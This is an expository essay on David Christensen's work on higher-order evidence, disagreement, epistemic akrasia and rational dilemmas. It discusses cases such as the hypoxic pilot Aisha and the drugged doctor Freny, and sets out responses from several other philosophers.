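Christensen admits that it would be more natural for Boris to argue directly from Peggy's presence at the party. But a natural argument may not be what justifies the conclusion, as he shows with an example from Michael Arsenault and Zachary Irving. A student taking a test that contains decoy answers is drawn to C, then notices that C depends on counting a 2 twice, and chooses A. Her equally able friend chooses C. It would be natural for the student to dismiss her friend's answer by saying that her friend counted the 2 twice.

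Now suppose that the test has just as many questions on which the right answer only looks like a decoy, and that in past disagreements of this kind the student's friend has been right as often as she has. The mathematical argument against C is the same as before, but the student can no longer dismiss her friend's answer. Christensen infers that in the original case, too, she was justified in dismissing it because people who think they have spotted a decoy on such tests are usually right, and not because of the mathematics.

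### The blood test

It is easy to say which evidence bears on P in Alicia's case, but not in most serious disagreements. Christensen describes Dora and Esa, who regard each other as equals. Dora thinks that volcanoes killed the dinosaurs, and Esa thinks that a meteor did. Many kinds of geological, biological and astronomical evidence bear on the question, and there is no simple way to separate it from everything else they know.

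A problem also arises when a single piece of evidence supports two conclusions and only one of them is in doubt. A doctor named Freny orders a blood test for a patient who may have disease D1 or disease D2. From the result, she correctly rules out D1 by a simple inference and D2 by complex statistical reasoning. She then learns that someone has given her a drug that spoils complex statistical reasoning but leaves simple reasoning intact. She should stay confident that the patient does not have D1 and become less confident about D2. But both conclusions rest on the same blood test, so she can't keep the evidence for one and discard the evidence for the other.

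Christensen solves this by setting aside what the test result directly shows about *either* disease, then asking how far Freny can trust each of her conclusions. She is a generally reliable doctor who ruled out D1 by simple reasoning that the drug does not affect, so she is probably right. She ruled out D2 by the kind of reasoning the drug impairs, so she may well be wrong. The blood test still counts against D1, but indirectly, through the conclusion Freny drew from it.

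Reasoning that is not in doubt regains its influence in this way, so nobody needs to separate the relevant evidence from the rest. Christensen's third formulation leaves out the direct bearing of *all* of a person's evidence on the claim. Dora can then estimate how likely she is to be right about the dinosaurs without listing everything that bears on their extinction.

All this assumes that people form an opinion before they learn about their reliability. Often the order is reversed, as when a pilot notices her altitude before she looks at her fuel gauges. In such cases, Christensen starts from the credence that would be rational if the person considered only the direct bearing of her evidence. If she imagined that she had already formed this credence herself, she would have to wonder why she couldn't remember doing so, and might conclude that something was badly wrong with her. He therefore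 has her imagine that the credence belongs to someone else who resembles her in everything that affects reliability.

This gives Christensen's final formulation. Let *c* be the credence that would be rational for a person to have in a claim, given only the direct bearing of her evidence. Her actual credence should reflect how likely the claim is when she sets aside that direct bearing and supposes that someone relevantly like her has arrived at *c* from the direct bearing of their own evidence.

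The new formulation makes rational belief depend on how a person would be likely to reason. Christensen imagines a drug that disrupts only modus ponens, the inference from X and "if X then Y" to Y. Gabi hears about the drug, is then told A and B, and wonders whether P is true. Gabi's credence in P should be high if someone like Gabi could work out P without using modus ponens, and lower if such a person would probably slip into using it without noticing. Christensen rejects the objection that Gabi's credence should be high either way because a rational person would avoid modus ponens. He replies that the same argument would make all higher-order evidence irrelevant, since a perfectly rational person would always respond correctly to her first-order evidence.

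### Self-trust and unlimited doubt

The principle applies to nearly everything that people believe on the basis of evidence, not just to cases of drugs and tiredness. Most people have some evidence of how reliable they are at most things, and even a small risk of error can matter. If Alicia's drug caused mistakes only 1 per cent of the time, or 0.01 per cent, there would be no point at which the risk suddenly stopped mattering. The principle's breadth raises the threat of scepticism. If a conspiracy theorist rejects most of what someone believes, that person would have to set aside so much when arguing with him that she might have no independent reason left to think herself the more reliable of the two.

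Christensen answers that people are entitled to trust their own thinking by default, before they have any evidence that it is reliable. Only substantial independent evidence can undermine this trust. If a person sets aside most of her beliefs, she also has little reason left to think that the conspiracy theorist is reliable, so she doesn't have to give way. This answer depends on the default entitlement, which Christensen defends only briefly, by arguing that it seems impossible to base beliefs rationally on a source that one can't rationally trust.

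Self-trust does not protect beliefs when there is strong evidence that they are unreliable, and Christensen thinks philosophers have such evidence. *Thoroughly Modest Believing* (Christensen 2026) cites David Bourget's analysis of a 2020 survey, according to which a philosopher is likely to disagree with a randomly chosen colleague on roughly half of 100 philosophical questions. A philosopher who was confident of many controversial views would have to think that he was either exceptionally talented or extremely lucky. In *Rationality for the Self-Aware*, Christensen accepts that most philosophers should not be confident of such views, though he calls this disappointing.

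Christensen has no solution for some cases in which the doubt extends to more of a person's reasoning. Hui volunteers to take a drug that disrupts both reasoning about birthdays and the ability to take account of such drugs. She hears A and B, and it seems to her that P must follow. She knows from earlier trials that trusting this impression often leads her to the wrong answer. But if she lowers her confidence because of the drug, she is using the other kind of reasoning that it disrupts. Christensen has no clear view of what she should believe, and he doesn't think a principle has to give an answer where there may not be one. The same may be true of a drug that ruined all of a person's thinking.

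A more ordinary case troubles Christensen more. Isaac is convinced that the president of his country is a habitual liar. He also loathes the president and knows this may distort his judgement of the president's honesty. But his loathing is also likely to distort his estimate of his own reliability and his opinion of the people who disagree with him. He should clearly be less confident than if his feelings affected only his view of the president. To work out how much less, he would seem to need a second hypothetical credence, about the reliability of the first, and Christensen does not know where, or whether, this would stop.

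### Applying the principle to itself

The independence principle is part of a broader view that Christensen calls Modest Believing, on which rational confidence appropriately reflects evidence of the believer's own fallibility. Modest Believing is itself a controversial philosophical view, so if it is true, nobody should be very confident of it. In his interview with Marshall, published by 3:16 AM as *disagreement 1*, Christensen jokes that he is probably a bit more confident of his view about disagreement than it allows. His earlier paper *Epistemic Modesty Defended* (2013) argues that this kind of self-undermining is uncomfortable but not a defect.

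Elga thought it made modest views inconsistent. Suppose a modest person meets experts who think rational people ignore evidence of their own fallibility, and she defers to them. Modesty seems to require her both to keep her modest opinions about other things and to give them up, because she now accepts the experts' theory. In 2010 Elga proposed that a modest view should make an exception for itself. People would defer to experts on other matters but stay fully confident of the modest view, however many experts rejected it. He did not consider this arbitrary, because he thought the alternative was inconsistency.

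Christensen rejects the exemption and imagines Twyla, who accepts it. She knows that experts disagree about Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about whether to take one box or two after a predictor has decided what to put in them, so she has only modest confidence in her own view of it. But she is fully confident of her theory of rationality, although experts disagree about that too. Both opinions come from the same kind of philosophical thinking, and she would struggle to explain how she had found a truth that so many epistemologists had missed.

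Christensen instead imagines a philosophy student named Modini, who follows Modest Believing without any exemption. When she first considers Newcomb's problem, her credence that one should take both boxes is 0.95. She lowers it to 0.75 after learning that just over 70 per cent of decision theorists agree with her and more than 20 per cent favour taking only one. She then meets some senior students who defend a theory called Authentic Believing by quoting Ayn Rand. According to this theory, rational people rely on their own judgement and ignore evidence that they are fallible. Modini has good reason to think that the students know more about rationality than she does, so she concludes that their theory is probably true. But she keeps her credence at 0.75, even though she now thinks that this is probably irrational.

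Modini is akratic, but the requirements of modesty are not inconsistent. Modest Believing required her to become more confident of the students' theory. As Christensen points out in discussing a similar case, it doesn't follow that she must also *form her other beliefs* as the theory recommends.

Christensen had previously defended some akratic beliefs by appealing to accuracy, and a similar defense may explain how Modini's beliefs could be rational. In *Epistemic Akrasia*, he describes a student named Chitra whose professors teach her that only deductive reasoning can make a belief rational, though they grant that beliefs based on past experience are generally accurate. Chitra has good reason to trust them, so she is confident that her sandwich will nourish her but thinks this confidence is irrational. Christensen thinks both attitudes are rational, because she has no reason to take irrationality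 of this kind as a sign that she is wrong about the sandwich. Modini could similarly say that ignoring her own fallibility would make her beliefs less accurate, and that she cares more about accuracy than rationality.

In his 2026 article, Christensen argues that this defence does not work for every modest believer, because the accuracy of a credence is itself a controversial subject. Philosophers often use the Brier score, which squares the distance between a credence and the truth, counting truth as 1 and falsehood as 0. Lower scores are better. If the probability that one should take both boxes is 0.75, a credence of 0.75 has an expected score of

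0.75 × 0.25² + 0.25 × 0.75² = 0.1875,

while a credence of 0.95 has an expected score of 0.2275. By this measure, Modini should expect her modest credence to be more accurate than the 0.95 that the students' theory recommends. But suppose that the students also persuade another modest beginner, Armod, to measure inaccuracy by plain distance, without squaring. The expected inaccuracy of 0.75 is then

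0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375,

and that of 0.95 is only 0.275. Armod should now expect the immodest credence to be *more* accurate, so he can't defend his modest one as Modini does.

Even so, Christensen thinks Armod's credence of 0.75 is rational. Someone who knows that a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time should have a credence of 0.6 in heads, even if she measures inaccuracy by plain distance and would therefore expect a credence of 1 to be more accurate. She is responding to evidence about the coin, which doesn't require an opinion about the accuracy of credences.

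Christensen now explains the difference between good and bad akrasia by whether the evidence of irrationality also bears on the question the belief is about. A man who does a calculation and then learns that he is short of oxygen has evidence that his confidence in the answer is irrational. He also has evidence that people in his condition often get calculations wrong, which is a reason to lose confidence even if he has no concept of rationality. By contrast, when Armod learns that his credence is not "authentic", he learns nothing that bears on how many boxes to take. This gives him no reason to change his credence, just as learning that a die is red would give him no reason to change his credence that it will land on two.

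Titelbaum would deny that Chitra and Modini can rationally accept a false theory of rationality. Christensen replies that if evidence that one has been drugged can make it rational to doubt a valid proof, evidence that experts disagree should be able to make it rational to doubt a correct theory of rationality.

According to its description, Christensen's *Judging One's Own Case* (2026) develops an account of how higher-order and ordinary evidence interact, to explain how people can assess their own thinking without begging the question. One implication it explores is that the correct theory of rationality may be impossible to believe rationally.

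## When every response breaks a requirement: the self-defeating belief and the pilot short of oxygen

The drugged volunteer sets aside good reasons and ends up unsure of an answer that follows from facts he doesn't doubt. Christensen thinks this is a flaw in the volunteer's beliefs, even though the volunteer can do no better. Christensen compares this with a more extreme case from an older debate. A neurologist knows of a device, and whoever wears it believes that her brain is in a certain state, S, if and only if her brain is *not* in S. The neurologist has watched many trials and is extremely confident that the device works. Then a colleague puts it on her head and switches it on.

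If she believes that her brain is in S, it isn't, and she can see that her belief is false. If she believes that it isn't in S, then it is, because she doesn't believe that it is, and she is wrong again. If she withholds judgement, she also doesn't believe that her brain is in S, so it is. Since she knows how the device works and knows that she is withholding, she can easily infer that her brain is in S. If she doesn't draw this inference, she fails to believe something for which she has excellent evidence. If she does, she again has a belief that she can see is false. Her colleague can think about her brain without this problem, because he isn't wearing the device.

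In 1987 Earl Conee and Roy Sorensen proposed opposite solutions. Conee would have her withhold judgement, go on believing the device works, and refuse to take the last step. He grants that this means not believing something evident, but thinks it would be worse to accept a claim knowing in advance that it would then be evidently false. Sorensen would have her refuse to believe that the device works on her. He thinks no evidence could make this belief rational, because anyone who held it would have to violate some condition of rationality, such as knowing her own beliefs or drawing simple inferences from them. Critics complained that Conee's standard of rationality was too low. Sorensen's solution looks just as strained in Reed Richter's example, where researchers have tested the device on 999 exact clones of the wearer.

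Christensen does not choose between the solutions. He points out that each has a drawback that would remain even if that solution were the best available.

He makes a similar point about anti-experts, people whose beliefs on some subject are reliably wrong. In *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid* (2005), Andy Egan and Adam Elga discuss a man who goes the wrong way whenever navigation gets difficult, even when he tries to correct for this. They advise him to suspend judgement about which way to turn, since he will then have no belief about it that could be wrong. They also describe a version in which suspending judgement doesn't solve the problem, because the correct turn is left whenever he does so. They conclude that there are limits to how much of an anti-expert a person can rationally believe herself to be.

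Christensen replies that a belief may commit someone to breaking a rational ideal and still be more rational than any alternative. Suppose a credible psychologist tells a woman that she underestimates the intelligence of people with certain accents, that her attempts to compensate will fail, and that she can't stop forming such judgements. If she believes him, her beliefs will conflict, but believing him may still be the most rational thing she can do.

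Christensen calls evidence "rationally toxic" if anyone who has it must fall short of some rational ideal. The neurologist's evidence is severely toxic, and it is hard to say what she should believe. The volunteer's evidence is less toxic, and Christensen thinks it is clear that he should lose confidence. People should heed such evidence even though it makes them fall short of an ideal, because they have no guarantee that they reasoned well. The volunteer had solved the puzzle correctly, so the warning only made his beliefs worse, but the same kind of warning can stop a tired doctor from acting on a misdiagnosis.

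### The Über-rule

Someone might object that the best possible response can't be flawed. Christensen uses the name "Über-rule" for a single rule that gives the right response to every possible body of evidence. People who followed it would sometimes be less confident of a claim than logic supports. But they would be responding correctly to all their evidence, so the objector sees no flaw in their response.

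Even if such a rule is possible, Christensen argues, it wouldn't stop respect for logic from being an ideal. Suppose that keeping promises and relieving suffering are both good, and that a moral Über-rule settles what to do when they conflict. A man who has promised to talk to his friend's plants while she is away does something good by talking to them, and it may be good only because he promised. The Über-rule doesn't change that. Respect for logic may likewise be what makes many beliefs rational, although something else sometimes takes priority over it. Christensen adds that the Über-rule would hide an interesting pattern. In his examples, the evidence that forces people to compromise these ideals is about their own thinking, not about trees or numbers.

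Lasonen-Aarnio rejects the Über-rule for different reasons. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents her argument, the rule would be too complex to grasp and too unlike the rules people ordinarily take themselves to follow. She also sees a problem for anyone who uses it to explain how higher-order evidence defeats beliefs. If the Über-rule is always correct, no evidence, however misleading, can defeat it. But if one rule can be immune to higher-order evidence, it is unclear why the ordinary rules of logic shouldn't be immune too.

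Darren Bradley defends the Über-rule against her in *Are There Indefeasible Epistemic Rules?* (2019). The complaint about complexity matters only if people must be able to use rules of rationality as guides, and Christensen (2021) doubts this in *Embracing Epistemic Dilemmas*. A theory may explain what makes beliefs rational without helping anyone to form them. Her question about immunity is harder to answer, but Christensen's account of good and bad akrasia suggests an answer. Evidence that the Über-rule is mistaken may bear only on the theory of rationality, in which case it gives nobody a reason to change their other beliefs.

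### Aisha's credences

In his 2021 article, Christensen describes a case in which both demands are easy to state. Aisha is flying a small, unpressurised plane. Her co-pilot, whom she has good reason to trust, tells her the two facts from Alicia's birthday puzzle, A and B, and she correctly infers P. Her instruments then show that she is high enough to have hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. She knows that hypoxia impairs moderately complex reasoning while leaving people feeling clear-headed, and that she has confidently made spectacular mistakes in this state before. Her co-pilot, an expert logician wearing an oxygen mask, then tells her, wrongly, that A and B do not entail P.

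Suppose, for illustration, that Aisha's credence in each of A and B is 0.995. She then gives each a probability of 0.005 of being false, so the probability that at least one is false can't be more than 0.01. The probability that both are true is therefore at least 0.99. Since P is true whenever A and B both are, P must be at least as probable:

Pr(P) ≥ Pr(A and B) ≥ 1 − (0.005 + 0.005) = 0.99.

Now suppose Aisha's record suggests that she gets such puzzles right only 70 per cent of the time when short of oxygen. If she lowers her credence in P to 0.7, her credence that P is false becomes 0.3. But P can be false only if A or B is false, and her credences make the probability of that at most 0.01.

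If she bet on these credences, she would be certain to lose money. She would pay $99.50 for a ticket worth $100 if A is true, and the same for a ticket on B. She would also sell, for $70, a ticket that pays its buyer $100 if P is true. These trades would cost her $129 overall. If A and B are both true, she collects $200 and pays out $100 on P. If only one of them is true, she collects $100 and may have to pay out $100 on P. She can't get back more than $100, so she loses at least $29 whoever was born in May.

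If Aisha keeps her credence in P at 0.99, she obeys the laws of probability but ignores the hypoxia, and begs the question just as the volunteer would. She could also make her credences consistent by lowering those in A and B to 0.85 each, but hypoxia gives her no reason to doubt what her co-pilot said about the birthdays.

Christensen concludes that Aisha will break some requirement of rationality whatever she believes, but he thinks it is clear that she should lose confidence in P. Some philosophers would therefore not call this a dilemma, because they reserve the word for cases in which no option is best. Christensen borrows Rosalind Hursthouse's notion of a *resolvable dilemma*, in which one option is the least bad but still leaves a moral "residue". For example, someone who misses dinner with a friend to save a drowning child does the right thing, but still breaks a promise. Aisha's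 residue is the mismatch between her credence in P and her credences in A and B. Christensen does not blame her for it, just as he would not blame someone with schizophrenia for having delusions, although the delusions are irrational.

### Separating the two demands

Several philosophers accept that Aisha faces two demands but deny that both come from a single standard of rationality. Alex Worsnip, in *The Conflict of Evidence and Coherence* (2018), distinguishes what the evidence supports from what rationality requires, which he takes to be a kind of coherence. Christensen applies this distinction to Aisha. Her evidence may support both P and the claim that her evidence does *not* support P. If she believes both, she follows her evidence but is incoherent, and therefore irrational. If she gives up P, she can be perfectly rational, though she no longer believes everything her evidence supports.

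Christensen objects that this makes rationality too easy to achieve. A man with a paranoid delusion that giant lizards run the world may also believe, because of the same delusion, that his evidence supports this. His beliefs may be coherent. Aisha's beliefs are also coherent if she stubbornly stays confident of P and insists that her evidence supports it. Worsnip suggests that irrationality should in some way be due to the person herself and not to a situation outside her control. Christensen replies that coherence isn't always under a person's control either. A patient may accept his psychiatrist's assurance that he has no evidence of being worthless, yet still be unable to stop believing that he is.

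In *The Epistemic Function of Higher-Order Evidence*, Declan Smithies distinguishes ideal from non-ideal rationality. His pilot correctly calculates that he has enough fuel for a detour to the Grand Canyon, then gets misleading evidence of hypoxia. Since the distances and his fuel still entail that he has enough, Smithies thinks that by ideal standards he should go on believing it. Non-ideal standards depend on which rule it would be best to *try* to follow, given that one may fail. In an example Smithies takes from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, the best thing Professor Procrastinate could do is agree to review a book and finish on time. But if he agrees, he probably won't finish, so he would do better to decline. Similarly, a pilot who ignores misleading warnings about his reasoning will also tend to ignore accurate ones. Smithies thinks that such a dogmatic belief can't amount to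 knowledge even when it is true, so by non-ideal standards the pilot should suspend judgement.

This account has an advantage over Christensen's because it explains why losing confidence is the better policy. But an ideal version of Aisha would stay confident of P while thinking her reasoning was probably faulty, so she would have to conclude that she had been lucky. Smithies accepts this because people sometimes have good evidence of a coincidence, but Christensen can't see this mixture of confidence and self-doubt as ideally rational. Mattias Skipper, in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic*, adds that the luck would soon become incredible. If faulty reasoning led to the truth half the time, an ideal logician who stayed confident of ten such proofs would have to believe in a run of luck with a probability of less than one in a thousand.

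In a passage Christensen quotes, Smithies has also argued that if nobody could meet all the requirements of rationality at once, there would be no value in meeting them all. Christensen answers that an efficient car is better than an inefficient one even though perfect efficiency is impossible.

Bradley (2025), in *Higher-Order Evidence and Normative Contextualism*, looks for the ambiguity in the word "ought". Bradley thinks that what someone ought to believe depends on what speakers take as given, which may be the truth, the person's beliefs, her first-order evidence or her total evidence. Whether it is true to call Michael Jordan tall similarly depends on the conversation, since he is tall for a person but not for a basketball player. Given only the restaurant bill, the diner who added correctly ought to keep her answer, but given her own judgement and her known reliability, she ought to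 be only 50 per cent confident of it.

Likewise, Aisha ought to be confident of P given only A and B, and ought to have a credence of 0.7 in P given only her judgement and her record. These claims are compatible. But her total evidence includes both the hypoxia and the two facts that entail P. On Bradley's account, her credence in P should match her reliability, so it should still be 0.7, and her credences still violate the laws of probability. His proposal explains why people who disagree about such cases may be talking about different bodies of evidence, but it doesn't remove the conflict from Aisha's own point of view.

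Nick Leonard, in *Epistemic Dilemmas and Rational Indeterminacy* (2020), keeps a single standard of rationality but holds that it is indeterminate which requirement applies. As Christensen explains the view, Aisha must satisfy as large a set of correct principles as can be satisfied together. One such set includes respect for her higher-order evidence, another includes the laws of probability, and there is no fact about which set is right. So whether she loses confidence or keeps it, her belief is neither definitely permissible nor definitely impermissible. Only a response that satisfies neither principle is definitely wrong. With the figures above, a compromise of 0.9 would be definitely wrong, because it is too low for the laws of probability and too high for someone with her record.

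Christensen's main objection is that losing confidence seems *definitely* more rational than keeping it, and increasingly so as the evidence of hypoxia gets stronger. He also argues that Leonard's verdicts can depend on how one counts principles. Suppose that L is a logical truth and M a logical falsehood, and that experts tell Chuck that L is true and that M and "L or M" are either both true or both false. Chuck has a credence of 1 in L and 0 in the other two. If the laws of probability count as one principle, it is indeterminate whether his credence in "L or M" is rational, because deferring to the experts permits it and the laws forbid it. But philosophers usually state the laws as three axioms, one of which gives every logical truth a credence of 1. Chuck could obey both that axiom and the experts by having a credence of 1 in all three claims. So if the axioms count separately, his credence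 of 0 in "L or M" is definitely irrational. The choice between these ways of counting seems arbitrary.

### What makes one response best

Leonard objects that if Aisha does better by losing confidence, something must make respect for higher-order evidence more important here than respect for logic, and that Christensen doesn't say what. Christensen replies that recognising dilemmas was never meant to provide a general formula for weighing such requirements, and that nobody has one for weighing a theory's simplicity against its fit with the data either.

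Skipper thinks the gap is more damaging. Christensen's view already conflicts with two attractive principles, that people ought to do only what they can do and that someone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both. Aisha can meet each requirement separately but not all of them together, so Christensen must reject one of these principles. His view also leaves open which requirement she should break. If he adds that she should break the logical one, Skipper sees little difference between his view and the simpler view that ideal rationality doesn't always require certainty about logic. Skipper suggests that logic may constrain how people reason but not which combinations of credences they may have.

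On Skipper's suggestion, though, there need be nothing wrong with having credences of 0.995 in A and B and 0.7 in P, whereas on Christensen's this combination is defective however Aisha arrived at it. Her certain loss on the bets gives some support to Christensen's view.

Aleks Knoks's *Misleading Higher-Order Evidence, Conflicting Ideals, and Defeasible Logic* (2021) offers a way to make such conflicts precise. In its example, Sherlock Holmes has correctly concluded that a maid committed a murder. He then learns that Moriarty has given him a drug that distorts the judgement of all but 5 per cent of detectives, and he doesn't know that he is immune. His evidence supports believing that the maid did it, but also believing that his evidence doesn't support that conclusion. He cannot coherently believe both. Holmes is required to hold each belief and to be coherent, and he can meet any two of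 these three requirements but not all three.

Knoks treats the requirements as defeasible, meaning that other considerations can override them. In his view, Holmes ought, all things considered, to satisfy as many of them as he can. Holmes should therefore hold at least one of the two beliefs, since holding neither would satisfy only the demand for coherence. Because Holmes can do this, Knoks denies that he faces a dilemma, though he agrees that whatever Holmes believes will be unfortunate in some way. Knoks and Christensen disagree partly about whether such a response can still be fully rational.

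Knoks adds weights to pick out a single best response, so that one requirement can override another, as the duty to save the drowning child overrides the promise of dinner. He argues that the weights must vary with the details. He thinks Holmes could rationally keep his belief if a security camera had filmed someone who looked just like the maid and the drug was known to affect only complex reasoning. But Christensen's independence principle gives the same result without weights, just as it lets the drugged doctor keep the conclusion she reached by simple reasoning.

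Expected accuracy does not settle whether Aisha's credence in P should be 0.7 or 0.99, because the comparison depends on how likely she takes P to be. If P is 70 per cent likely, a credence of 0.7 has an expected Brier score of 0.21 and a credence of 0.99 has one of about 0.294, so she should expect 0.7 to be more accurate. But if P is 99 per cent likely, as her credences in A and B require, the scores are about 0.094 for 0.7 and 0.010 for 0.99, so she should expect 0.99 to be more accurate. To prefer 0.7 for its accuracy, Aisha must already have set aside the fact that A and B entail P, and whether she should do that is the point in dispute.

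The comparison with simplicity and fit is also imperfect. Scientists often trade some of one for some of the other, whereas a credence of 0.7 fully matches Aisha's record and doesn't respect the logic at all. Someone who breaks a promise to save a drowning child also sets the promise aside completely, and nobody infers that promises don't matter. But it is easy to say why the child's life matters more than the promise. Christensen can point out that Aisha would be reckless to trust her reasoning, which is good evidence that she should lose confidence in P, but he has no comparable account of why her hypoxia should count for more than the logic.
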